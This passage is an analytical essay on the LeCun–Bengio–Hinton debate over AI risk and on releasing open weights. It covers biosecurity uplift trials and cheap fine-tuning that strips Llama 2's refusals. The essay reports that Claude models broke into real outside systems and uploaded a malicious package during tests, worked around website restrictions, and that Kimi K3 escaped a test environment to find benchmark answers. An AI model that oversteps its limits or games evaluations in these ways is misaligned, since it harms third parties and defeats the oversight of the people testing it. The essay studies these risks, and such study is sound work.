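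All four gave The Hub their main arguments shortly beforehand. Bengio argued that once very powerful AI was easy to obtain, somebody malicious or misguided would almost certainly misuse it or lose control of it. Tegmark described three routes to disaster: an AI pursuing a badly chosen goal, a person using AI to kill, and a slow process in which companies and armies that hand decisions to machines outcompete those that don't, until people are no longer in control or needed. LeCun said that AI safety was "just another engineering problem".

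Mitchell was more sceptical than LeCun. She said AI systems had no desires and that people projected intentions onto anything that spoke their language. As an example, she cited a story she had seen in the New York Times. It said that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) and lied to him about why. She looked into it and found that a person had typed everything in and suggested hiring someone, and that the model could not access the web. She found only malicious use plausible, and she expected society's many layers of institutions to absorb it.

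A post by Karl von Wendt, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023), describes what happened on stage. Von Wendt was openly on Bengio's side. By his account, LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible and compared the risk of extinction to that of an asteroid strike, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million. Mitchell would not give a number. (Von Wendt first reported that Bengio put the risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments: that was the estimate for superhuman AI arriving at all, and it came from a show of hands at a workshop.)

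Mitchell also argued that a superintelligent system would be clever enough to understand what people really wanted. One commenter regretted that neither Bengio nor Tegmark had given the obvious reply that it might understand and not care. Another commenter raised a difficulty for Bengio and Tegmark's side, which was that even if a very intelligent system could have any goal, this only makes a dangerous goal possible, and people might easily train systems to have harmless ones. Only evidence about how real systems behave could advance that argument, and there was little in 2023.

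Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI posed an existential threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it is unknown how many people replied. The first count showed 61% support and a later one showed 64%. The organisers used the later count to declare LeCun and Mitchell the winners by a swing of three points (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). A notice from Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinion, but more people may have done so, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. With such a small shift and an unknown number of replies, it's hard to say that either side won.

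### The record to late 2026

Later evidence has counted most heavily against LeCun's claim that language models cannot reason. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The Riemann hypothesis was settled with the help of AI in the same month. No model could have copied these results from its training data, because nobody had found them before.

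AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a task requires planning and thousands of small steps, and if errors accumulated as LeCun's formula implies, a model would almost never finish. His formula fails because models can test their work and fix it. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so harder problems get more tokens and therefore more computation. LeCun had foreseen systems that plan before answering, but he thought their design would be "extremely different" from that of a language model. The leading models still begin by learning to predict text. His bet that such models would disappear runs until mid-2028.

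LeCun's forecast that human-level AI was at least a decade away will be wrong if it arrives before 2034. Models still fall some way short of it. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Proofs and programs are also poor tests of whether a system understands the physical world, which LeCun considered essential. But he had thought human-level AI was distant largely because language models could not reason and plan, and that argument no longer holds. Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years looks like a much better guess.

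The premise of gradual progress has held up in part. Abilities grew from one release to the next, and no laboratory suddenly produced a superintelligence. But turbojet engineers had decades, while less than three years passed between LeCun telling TIME that these systems could not invent anything and the proofs of 2026.

The most direct evidence on guardrails is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at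 concealment in these cases. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

People set the goals in these tests, as LeCun said they would, but the models still went beyond what people intended. This resembles Bengio's picture of a system that pursues G at the expense of S, and it weakens the case that setting a system's goals is enough to keep it within bounds. However, human error played a large part, and the models at first had no reason to doubt the simulation. LeCun could also fairly call these the kind of accidents engineers learn from, since nobody died and Anthropic investigated and published its findings.

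The incidents provide almost no evidence about whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate. The models were trying to complete their assignments, and Anthropic's findings don't show them seeking power or protecting themselves. The incidents also don't show whether a system much more capable than people would do either. Because the models were all language models, the incidents don't show whether LeCun's objective-driven design would be safer.

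LeCun said that if scaling language models did lead to human-level intelligence, the result would be "intrinsically unsafe", but he was calm because he was sure it would not. By 2026, language models had advanced much further than he expected. Someone who accepts both his remark and this progress has reason to worry, even if they reject Bengio's and Hinton's arguments.

### From the forecast to the weights

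In 2024 the two sides held similar views about the models that people could already download. LeCun told TIME that existing systems were "really not that smart" and that future ones were "a different story". Bengio wrote that releasing existing systems was plausibly helping safety more than harming it, because academics could study them. If current models are harmless and dangerous ones are decades away, publishing the weights of current models carries very little risk, and the decision about later models can wait.

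Bengio thought dangerous models might be only a few years away, and that their developers might not recognise the danger in time. On this view, the risk grows with the number of people who can get a model, because any of them might give it a catastrophic goal or lose control of it. He estimated that giving a thousand times fewer people access would reduce the overall risk almost a thousandfold.

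## The case against releasing powerful weights

Hinton and Bengio made their case in talks, blog posts and statements to politicians. It rests on four premises:

1. Some future models will be able to cause a disaster if a malicious or careless person gets hold of them.
2. Once a developer has released the weights, nobody can recall them or make users install a correction.
3. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning.
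4. Training such a model costs more than nearly anyone can pay, and releasing the weights removes that barrier.

Opponents of release argue that developers should withhold the weights of any model above a certain level of capability. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought that open release had so far done more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the most extreme dangers, but they expected this to change soon. Their main worries were that models would enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and help people make biological and chemical weapons. Researchers have since tested the weapons concern in trials with human participants.

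The case against releasing powerful weights does not depend on human-level AI. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, submitted to a US Senate forum that December, pointed out that an AI able to design a lethal and highly contagious virus would be very dangerous "even if it struggled with other tasks". LeCun could therefore have been wrong about releasing weights even if human-level machines were decades away, as he believed.

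Hacking is the danger that government testers have measured most directly in recent open-weight models. In 2026 American and British evaluators gave Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, initial access to a simulated corporate network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The evaluators had deliberately made the network vulnerable, which makes the result less alarming. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. But Britain's AI Security Institute warned that the growing skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

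Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. When a software company finds a flaw in an ordinary program, it publishes a patch and most users install it. The developer of a released model can publish a corrected version too, but as Seger and colleagues observed, a person who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Bengio accepted that people also trick closed models into answering harmful requests, but wrote that the company can then fix a closed model for everybody.

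Releasing a model's weights can even weaken the safeguards on other companies' closed models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't recall published ones, which is a reason to wait when in doubt. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought irreversibility also counted against restrictions. He argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing AI development would concentrate power in a few companies, and that the effects might be "impossible to undo". This is a reasonable objection to permanent licensing systems, but a much weaker one to a company holding back one model for a year while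 people test it.

### Bombs, uranium and a virus

At a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024, Hinton compared open-sourcing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. "Bad actors can then fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things," he added, according to Balakrishnan and McIntyre.

The comparison mainly illustrates the premise about cost. Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because building them takes a whole industry, and a shop that sold them ready-made would remove that obstacle. The comparison illustrates irreversibility less well, because a shop can stop selling bombs and its customers can't copy the ones they bought, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy and share them.

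It also fails in an obvious way, because a bomb is good for only one thing. LeCun had called the analogy "ridiculous" at a festival in Cannes that same week. He said that any powerful technology could do good or harm, and that people should ask whether humanity would be better off with AI or without it. Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics, said on the same panel that nuclear weapons were one specific application of a wider technology, whereas AI had many. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute replied that nobody had to be certain of destruction, only to accept that it had some probability. Humanity had already decided to handle certain technologies carefully, he said, and gave human cloning as an example. (Wodecki (2024), in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*, reported the discussion.)

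LeCun's objection applies to people who want to ban AI, and Hinton was not proposing a ban. Rossi's objection is more useful because it suggests a better comparison, to nuclear technology, which also provides electricity and cancer treatment. Governments still don't let people buy enriched uranium.

Hinton later adopted more or less this version. He compared the weights of a large model to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. A group that has the material still has work to do, but much less, just as someone with the weights can skip the expensive training and go straight to fine-tuning. This comparison illustrates the point about cost better than the shop comparison does, and it allows for peaceful uses.

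Bengio had already mentioned uranium in his December 2023 statement, but to make a point about oversight. He wrote that governments know where uranium is and must also know where the most advanced models are. If a company released such a model, it would end up on countless machines, and no one could tell the government who had it or what they were doing with it. This argument relies on the premise that nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

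Unlike weights, uranium is heavy, radioactive and scarce, so inspectors can find it and weigh it. A file of weights leaves no such traces, and copying it costs almost nothing. That makes release more worrying, but it also raises the question of whether withholding weights works at all. Howard thought it did not. He disliked the word "proliferation", which the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* had borrowed from the nuclear debate, because people who copy software normally call it installing or sharing. In his view, weights were just numbers, and people who badly wanted them would get them through theft, bribery or blackmail. Others could train their own for about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford.

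Howard was probably right about spies and large companies. Bengio largely agreed with him on theft, and wrote in 2024 that AI laboratories needed far stronger security as their models improved. But a lone criminal or a small extremist group usually can't bribe an engineer at OpenAI, let alone spend $100 million. Withholding weights keeps a model from them even if a foreign intelligence service gets a copy.

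In an interview for AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*, LeCun repeated his reply to Hinton that AI is not meant to kill people. His reply concerns what designers intend, but Hinton was worried about what users might do. The interviewer then asked whether LeCun would still insist on open release once AI was powerful enough to affect humanity, and according to AsianFin, he clearly said yes. That seems to go further than his September 2023 testimony to senators that not every model should be open.

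In July 2024, Bengio asked whether scientists who had the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus should share it publicly. He wrote that readers who would keep it secret should think twice about publishing the weights of a human-level AI. He called the question of whether freely shared knowledge is always good "painful for me".

Bengio's comparison with publishing the genetic sequence of a deadly virus is closer than the comparison with the bomb, because a sequence and a set of weights are both information, and neither can be taken back once released. It also answers LeCun's charge of obscurantism, since a person can value open science and still oppose publishing such a sequence. But the case against publishing is less obvious than Bengio implied. Scientists often publish the sequences of dangerous viruses. When Chinese researchers posted the genome of the new coronavirus in January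 2020, vaccine developers started using it within days. A sequence also can't hurt anyone without a laboratory, while a model needs only a computer to run, although some of the harms it might help with would require a laboratory too. Whether to publish a sequence depends on the virus and on who would use the sequence and for what, and Bengio thought much the same about releasing models.

### Undoing the safeguards

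The premise about safeguards has the best experimental support. In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had altered Meta's chat model so that it almost never refused a harmful request. They used a single processor and spent less than $200. They gave the model 783 requests before and after the change, covering seven kinds of misuse such as hacking. They also gave both versions two standard tests of general ability, the MMLU exam and HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense.

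| | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 783 | 744 (95%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| MMLU score | 62% | 63% |
| HellaSwag score | 82% | 83% |

The alteration removed the model's refusals and left it as capable as before. Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered weights and the training data so that others could not easily repeat the work.

These figures measure whether the model would answer, not whether its answers would help a criminal. Lermen and colleagues thought the danger from models of that time was limited, but they worried about later ones. A determined user could in any case have started from the base version of Llama 2. The experiment does show that a company can't make a dangerous model safe to publish by training it to refuse.

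Touvron and colleagues reported that training the largest Llama 2 model took 1,720,320 processor-hours. For this comparison, the assumed rental price is $2 per processor-hour, but the result doesn't depend much on it.

- Training: 1,720,320 hours × $2 = about $3.4 million.
- Altering: less than $200.
- Ratio: $3.4 million ÷ $200 = about 17,000.

At half the rental price, the ratio of the two costs would still be more than 8,000. One processor would need 196 years to train the model, while $200 would rent it for about four days. The real gap was wider, because the $3.4 million leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data collection, while the $200 includes producing the training examples. Once Meta had released the weights, anyone could have a model that refused almost nothing for about $200, plus the cost of running it.

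But this ratio concerns removing refusals. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks is harder, because somebody has to assemble suitable data and know how to train on it. Seger and colleagues thought a graduate course in machine learning would provide enough knowledge for fine-tuning, though experience would help. Bengio also worried about added skills. He cited a Swiss study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had seen the other person's Facebook page, and asked what would happen if somebody fine-tuned such a system on millions of conversations to make it more persuasive.

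The cost barrier to training also falls over time, whether or not developers release weights. Seger and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million. They also reported that the cost of matching GPT-3 fell from at least $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 by September 2022, a roughly tenfold drop in a little over two years. If that rate continued, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million a little over two years later and $1 million after about four and a half years. Withholding weights therefore delays the spread of a given ability but can't prevent it permanently.

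Nobody has solved the safeguard problem since. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, found that slight fine-tuning still removed most refusals in several newer small models. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, notes that people can already download thousands of versions of advanced open models with every safeguard removed.

Howard accepted this premise completely. He wrote that an open model could never offer the same guarantees as a closed one that a regulator had approved, even if the two were identical, because anyone could fine-tune the open one. But he drew the opposite conclusion. Since no general-purpose tool can be made incapable of harm, he argued, governments should regulate what people do with models and protect the places where harm could happen, such as laboratories with machines that print DNA. He also argued that training a model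 could not be a harmful act in itself, because a model does no harm until someone uses it.

Protecting laboratories is a good idea under any policy. Rules about use are hard to enforce because officials can't see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer. The law can punish that person afterwards, as it does with most crimes, but that is too late if the crime is releasing a deadly virus.

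### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If people can always undo a model's refusals, a developer might instead filter the training data so that the model never learns how to make a pathogen or break into a computer. Lermen and colleagues wrote that filtering might help somewhat, but that it doesn't deal with abilities that are useful for both good and bad purposes.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported encouraging results in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models largely withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material, and the filtering did not visibly damage their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

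Moonshot tried something similar with hacking in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion weights. Fears were growing that AI could make hacking much easier, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Its predecessor, K3, had attracted attention in August by escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so as not to push the limits of what freely available models could do. Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

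| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. Without them, it would have scored 57 points higher than K3, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model that still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. An attacker who wanted a model slightly better at hacking could download DeepSeek's instead. The scores also apply only to K3.1 Pro as released, and somebody with the weights could try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning.

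The two attempts probably differed because of the kind of knowledge involved. Much of what a person needs to know about a particular pathogen is specialised facts that most chatbot users will never miss. But finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill as fixing it, and programming is one of the main things people want these models for. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It is hard to see how a developer could make a model that good at programming but bad at hacking. Filtering therefore weakens the case for withholding weights when the danger comes from specialised facts, but so far it has done little to weaken the case when the danger is hacking.

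### Where to draw the line

On 25 July 2023, a week after the release of Llama 2, Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee about who should have access to powerful models. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he named four things that governments could influence: who has access to an AI system, whether it does what its operators intend, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. On access, he observed that the authorities let very few people fly passenger jets or hold a security clearance, and choose them for their skill and trustworthiness.

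He proposed something similar for AI, with only licensed people and organisations having access to the source code and weights of advanced models "beyond a critical threshold of competency". To stop a handful of corporations from holding all the power, a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations would have to spread the benefits, through public funding or a commitment to the global public good. A licensed university could have studied the weights of an advanced model, but it couldn't have posted them online.

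By December he had worked out more of the details. A regulator and not a chief executive should decide whether a company may release a powerful model, Bengio told the Senate forum, and the company should have to prove that the model is safe, as a drug manufacturer does. He also wanted several publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies, so that if one lost control of its AI the others could help to defend against it. (He doubted that simply giving everyone a powerful AI would achieve the same thing.)

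He suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide to which models might be dangerous. This is easy to measure before a model exists, but it becomes less accurate as developers learn to build more capable models with less computation, and he accepted that regulators would have to keep adjusting it. Testing a finished model can miss abilities, which developers have often discovered only after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and on the risks of the particular setting.

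Anyone setting a threshold also has to consider competitors. The British AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. If one company withholds a model and another publishes an equally good one six months later, the first company has delayed public access by six months. That delay can still be worthwhile, because defenders can use it to find and repair weak points. Seger and colleagues recommended withholding some models "at least initially" for this kind of reason, and thought they might become safe to release as society's defences improved.

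In July 2024 Bengio conceded that open-sourcing AI "may plausibly currently be more beneficial than detrimental to safety", which was consistent with the threshold he had proposed a year earlier. He hedged this heavily and tied it to the systems of the day, which were apparently too weak to cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. He thought that anyone who believed in democracy would want elected governments to decide when to stop open releases. For models beyond the threshold, he suggested giving trusted researchers controlled access, with technical measures to prevent them from taking the code away.

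Hinton was blunter, saying after a lecture in Cambridge in May 2023 that the danger of open source was that it "enables more crazies to do crazy things", as Tech Monitor reported. If the technology was going to be dangerous, he thought it might be better for "a few big companies", preferably in several countries, to develop it and learn how to control it. In Toronto the following February, he said it was no longer possible to slow AI down because there was too much money in it, and urged regulators to concentrate on closing off large language models. The Logic's headline described this as a call to ban open-source models. Hinton spoke of "big" models, so he presumably had some limit in mind, but he said much less than Bengio about where it should be or who should set it.

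Hinton was prepared to leave the most powerful models with a few large companies, which was very close to the outcome LeCun feared most. Bengio, by contrast, designed his licences and public laboratories partly to prevent that outcome. The four premises are reasons to keep dangerous weights from the general public, but not reasons to entrust them to Google or OpenAI.

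## What the evidence showed about misuse

Hinton and Bengio assumed that some models would be able to help people cause a disaster. Starting in 2023, researchers tested whether existing models could do this, and most of the best-known experiments concerned biological weapons. LeCun cited one of these experiments and Bengio cited another.

### Harm compared with what

A model that gives dangerous answers isn't necessarily dangerous to release, because the same answers may be in a library. What matters for the decision is marginal risk, the harm that a released model adds to what people could do anyway. It is the difference between two probabilities:

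marginal risk = P(harm if the developer releases the weights) − P(harm if it doesn't)

The second probability depends on what else people can use. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that an open model with its refusals removed would bring the yearly chance of a deadly man-made outbreak to 1.5%.

| What attackers can use already | Yearly chance of an outbreak | What the open model adds |
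|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| A search engine and a closed model with weak safeguards | 1.4% | 0.1 points |
| A search engine and a closed model with strong safeguards | 1.1% | 0.4 points |

A defender of the release can correctly say that it adds 0.1 points and an opponent that it adds 0.5, even though the open model is the same in every row. If companies improve the safeguards on their closed models, the marginal risk of releasing an equally capable open one goes up.

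Even the smallest figure in the table may be too much. If the outbreak killed a million people, an added annual risk of 0.1 percentage points would mean a thousand more expected deaths a year. Comparing each release only with what is already available can also hide a gradual rise, since ten releases that each add 0.1 points together add a full point.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a checklist. The 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta, who had pressed for the full release of Llama 2, and staff of Hugging Face and Mozilla, so open models had friends in the group. They thought that anyone who analyses a kind of misuse should:

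1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six of them incomplete. They wrote that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but that it could not show on its own that open models had increased the risk.

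The clearest harm Kapoor and colleagues found was the use of open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. People could make such pictures before these models existed, and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But people could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and anybody could then use the result, often on a phone or laptop. A company with a closed model can block such requests. The researchers judged the marginal risk of open models considerable and the harm already demonstrated. This harm hardly figured in the dispute between LeCun, Hinton and Bengio.

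"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rated the marginal risk low for one kind of hacking, the automated search for software flaws, because tools for this had existed for years and defenders could use the new models too. The rating assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. It applied to the models of early 2024 and should be redone now that an open model, Kimi K3, has completed a simulated attack on a corporate network.

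The checklist doesn't compare risks with benefits, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues also left out scenarios of AI takeover, which they called speculative. Their method applies to the argument about misuse but not to Hinton and Bengio's fear that people might lose control of AI.

### Two exercises at MIT

In July 2023 Bengio told senators that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving "advice to design pandemic-grade pathogens". He linked to a paper from the previous month, in which Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) asked *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.)

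Non-scientists on an MIT course, in three groups of three or four, had an hour to use several chatbots. The chatbots named four viruses that scientists already regarded as pandemic threats, and directed the groups to published research on them. Refusals were rare and easy to get round.

No group tried the same task with only a search engine, so there is no way to tell what the chatbots added. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They wrote that chatbots could not yet lead a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, mainly because the public knew of no suitable virus. Of the four viruses, smallpox would certainly spread but was out of a non-scientist's reach, and the other three were not especially likely to cause a pandemic. Bengio's word "design" therefore overstated the result. The groups also used closed and open chatbots together,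 so the exercise is poor evidence about open weights in particular.

Some of the same researchers soon studied open weights directly. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues gave 17 people two versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights: Meta's chat model and a version that developers had fine-tuned to answer anything. The participants, who ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to find out how somebody might obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to it, and virologists thought it very unlikely to spread.

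The participants had to pose as terrorists and say so openly, because Meta's model nearly always refuses such blatant requests. It could therefore stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the altered version could show what happens once somebody removes those safeguards.

The altered model nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found it much more useful than Meta's version. None of them got everything they needed, although one came very close. The models also invented references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. The researchers, who already knew the answers, could get all the key information from the altered model in less than an hour.

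A self-declared terrorist unsurprisingly gets more help from a model that never refuses. The more important comparison was with the web, but no participant in the study used the web alone. Kapoor and colleagues found that the study lacked four of their six steps for assessing risk, including an estimate of the existing risk and evidence of the marginal risk.

Gopal and colleagues had expected this objection. They claimed that even if people can find the same facts elsewhere, a model saves time and makes a plan look achievable, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". This is plausible, since people constantly ask chatbots about things they could look up. But the researchers did not measure how much time the model saved or whether it changed what anyone would attempt. They were forecasting when they concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the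 means to get pandemic viruses.

### RAND, OpenAI and "it doesn't"

The next two studies did include people who had only the internet. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which RAND did not name.

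Eight experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for its biology and four for its operations. The plan's overall viability was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, rather than the ordinary average of 5, because an attack needs both to work.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a model averaged 3.30. No plan came close to being workable. The answers that worried the researchers mostly matched information already easy to find online.

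LeCun cited the study in his interview with TIME on 26 January, when the interviewer suggested that open models might fall into the wrong hands. He said RAND had examined how much easier current systems made it to come up with bioweapons, and "the answer is: it doesn't." He said models more or less repeat their public training data, "which means you can get it from Google".

His explanation was close to RAND's own. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could usefully help with. But they found only that there was no statistically significant difference, which doesn't show that the effect was zero and so is a weaker claim than "it doesn't". The p-value for the difference between the two averages was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

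The range of effects that the results allow is more informative. From the published scores it is possible to work out a rough 95% confidence interval, which runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The results are therefore compatible with a model that made plans clearly worse, and also with one that raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3. With only twelve plans, a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. (In LeCun's favour, a score of 4.3 still describes a plan with multiple flaws.)

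The study had another weakness as evidence for open release. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and most teams using it complained and turned to Google instead. An open model with its refusals removed would have answered those questions. But refusals can't fully explain the result, because the second model answered more freely and the teams using it scored slightly lower than those with no model.

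RAND also added a team skilled at getting around model refusals. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all, but did not go through the full panel discussion that lowered the other scores. The team got this result mainly by reading academic papers and hardly at all from the model. This supports LeCun's view that the information was already public.

Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the models were from being useful, and they recommended monitoring later models. LeCun partly agreed in the same answer to TIME, calling future systems "a different story". He still favoured releasing them, but a test of two models from 2023 could not support that position, so he needed other arguments.

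OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published five days after the interview, describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each person answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

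Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of the students' answers by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift", where uplift means the improvement in people's performance when a model helps them.

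Whether OpenAI found a significant difference depended partly on its statistical method. It compared the groups on five measures, for five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes up to 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of those would look significant by chance. Researchers commonly correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.1% here, and no difference was significant at that level. But OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

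This caution makes sense when testing a new drug, where the worst mistake is to announce a benefit that isn't there. OpenAI pointed out that in a safety test, missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. It also admitted that with 100 people the trial could detect only very large effects.

The experts' results are more relevant to open weights because their version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. That may be why they gained less, although experts may also ask better questions.

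Other findings supported LeCun's position. OpenAI's researchers found more dangerous information online than they had expected, including detailed instructions, but biological terrorism has been rare. They inferred that the main obstacle was probably something other than information, such as access to a laboratory or the skill to work in one. No experiment had yet tested whether a model helped people overcome such obstacles.

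### The American government's answer

Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the task and received 332 public comments. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, adopted marginal risk as the test, so that open models would not face stricter rules than other equally risky systems. NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions.

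NTIA wanted the government to monitor the risks instead. Its *Recommendations* describe how officials would choose warning signs for each kind of harm, set a threshold for each, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed it. Officials would also test the best closed models, because open models could be expected to acquire the same abilities later. The agency called this delay the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, since the ability may be impossible to remove afterwards.

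NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models. Waiting for evidence is therefore risky, because nobody can recall released weights. But NTIA argued that a ban would stop much of the research that produces the evidence.

Both sides could find support in this, but for the time being NTIA's position was much closer to LeCun's. NTIA expected the government to prove that a restriction was needed, while Bengio wanted developers to prove that a powerful model was safe before they released it.

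### Trials since 2025

A year later, the developers of closed models were more concerned. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety framework (Fortune, 2025). In a post about its preparations, it wrote that it was not acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. It then put ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, in the high category. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices.

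Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, partly because the model had helped novices in the company's own trials make notably better plans for acquiring bioweapons.

These decisions show that the companies could no longer rule out their models contributing seriously to an attack, but not that the models would enable one. A company may choose to be cautious well before that point. OpenAI's measures included monitoring users and enforcing its rules against them, which the developer of an open model can't do.

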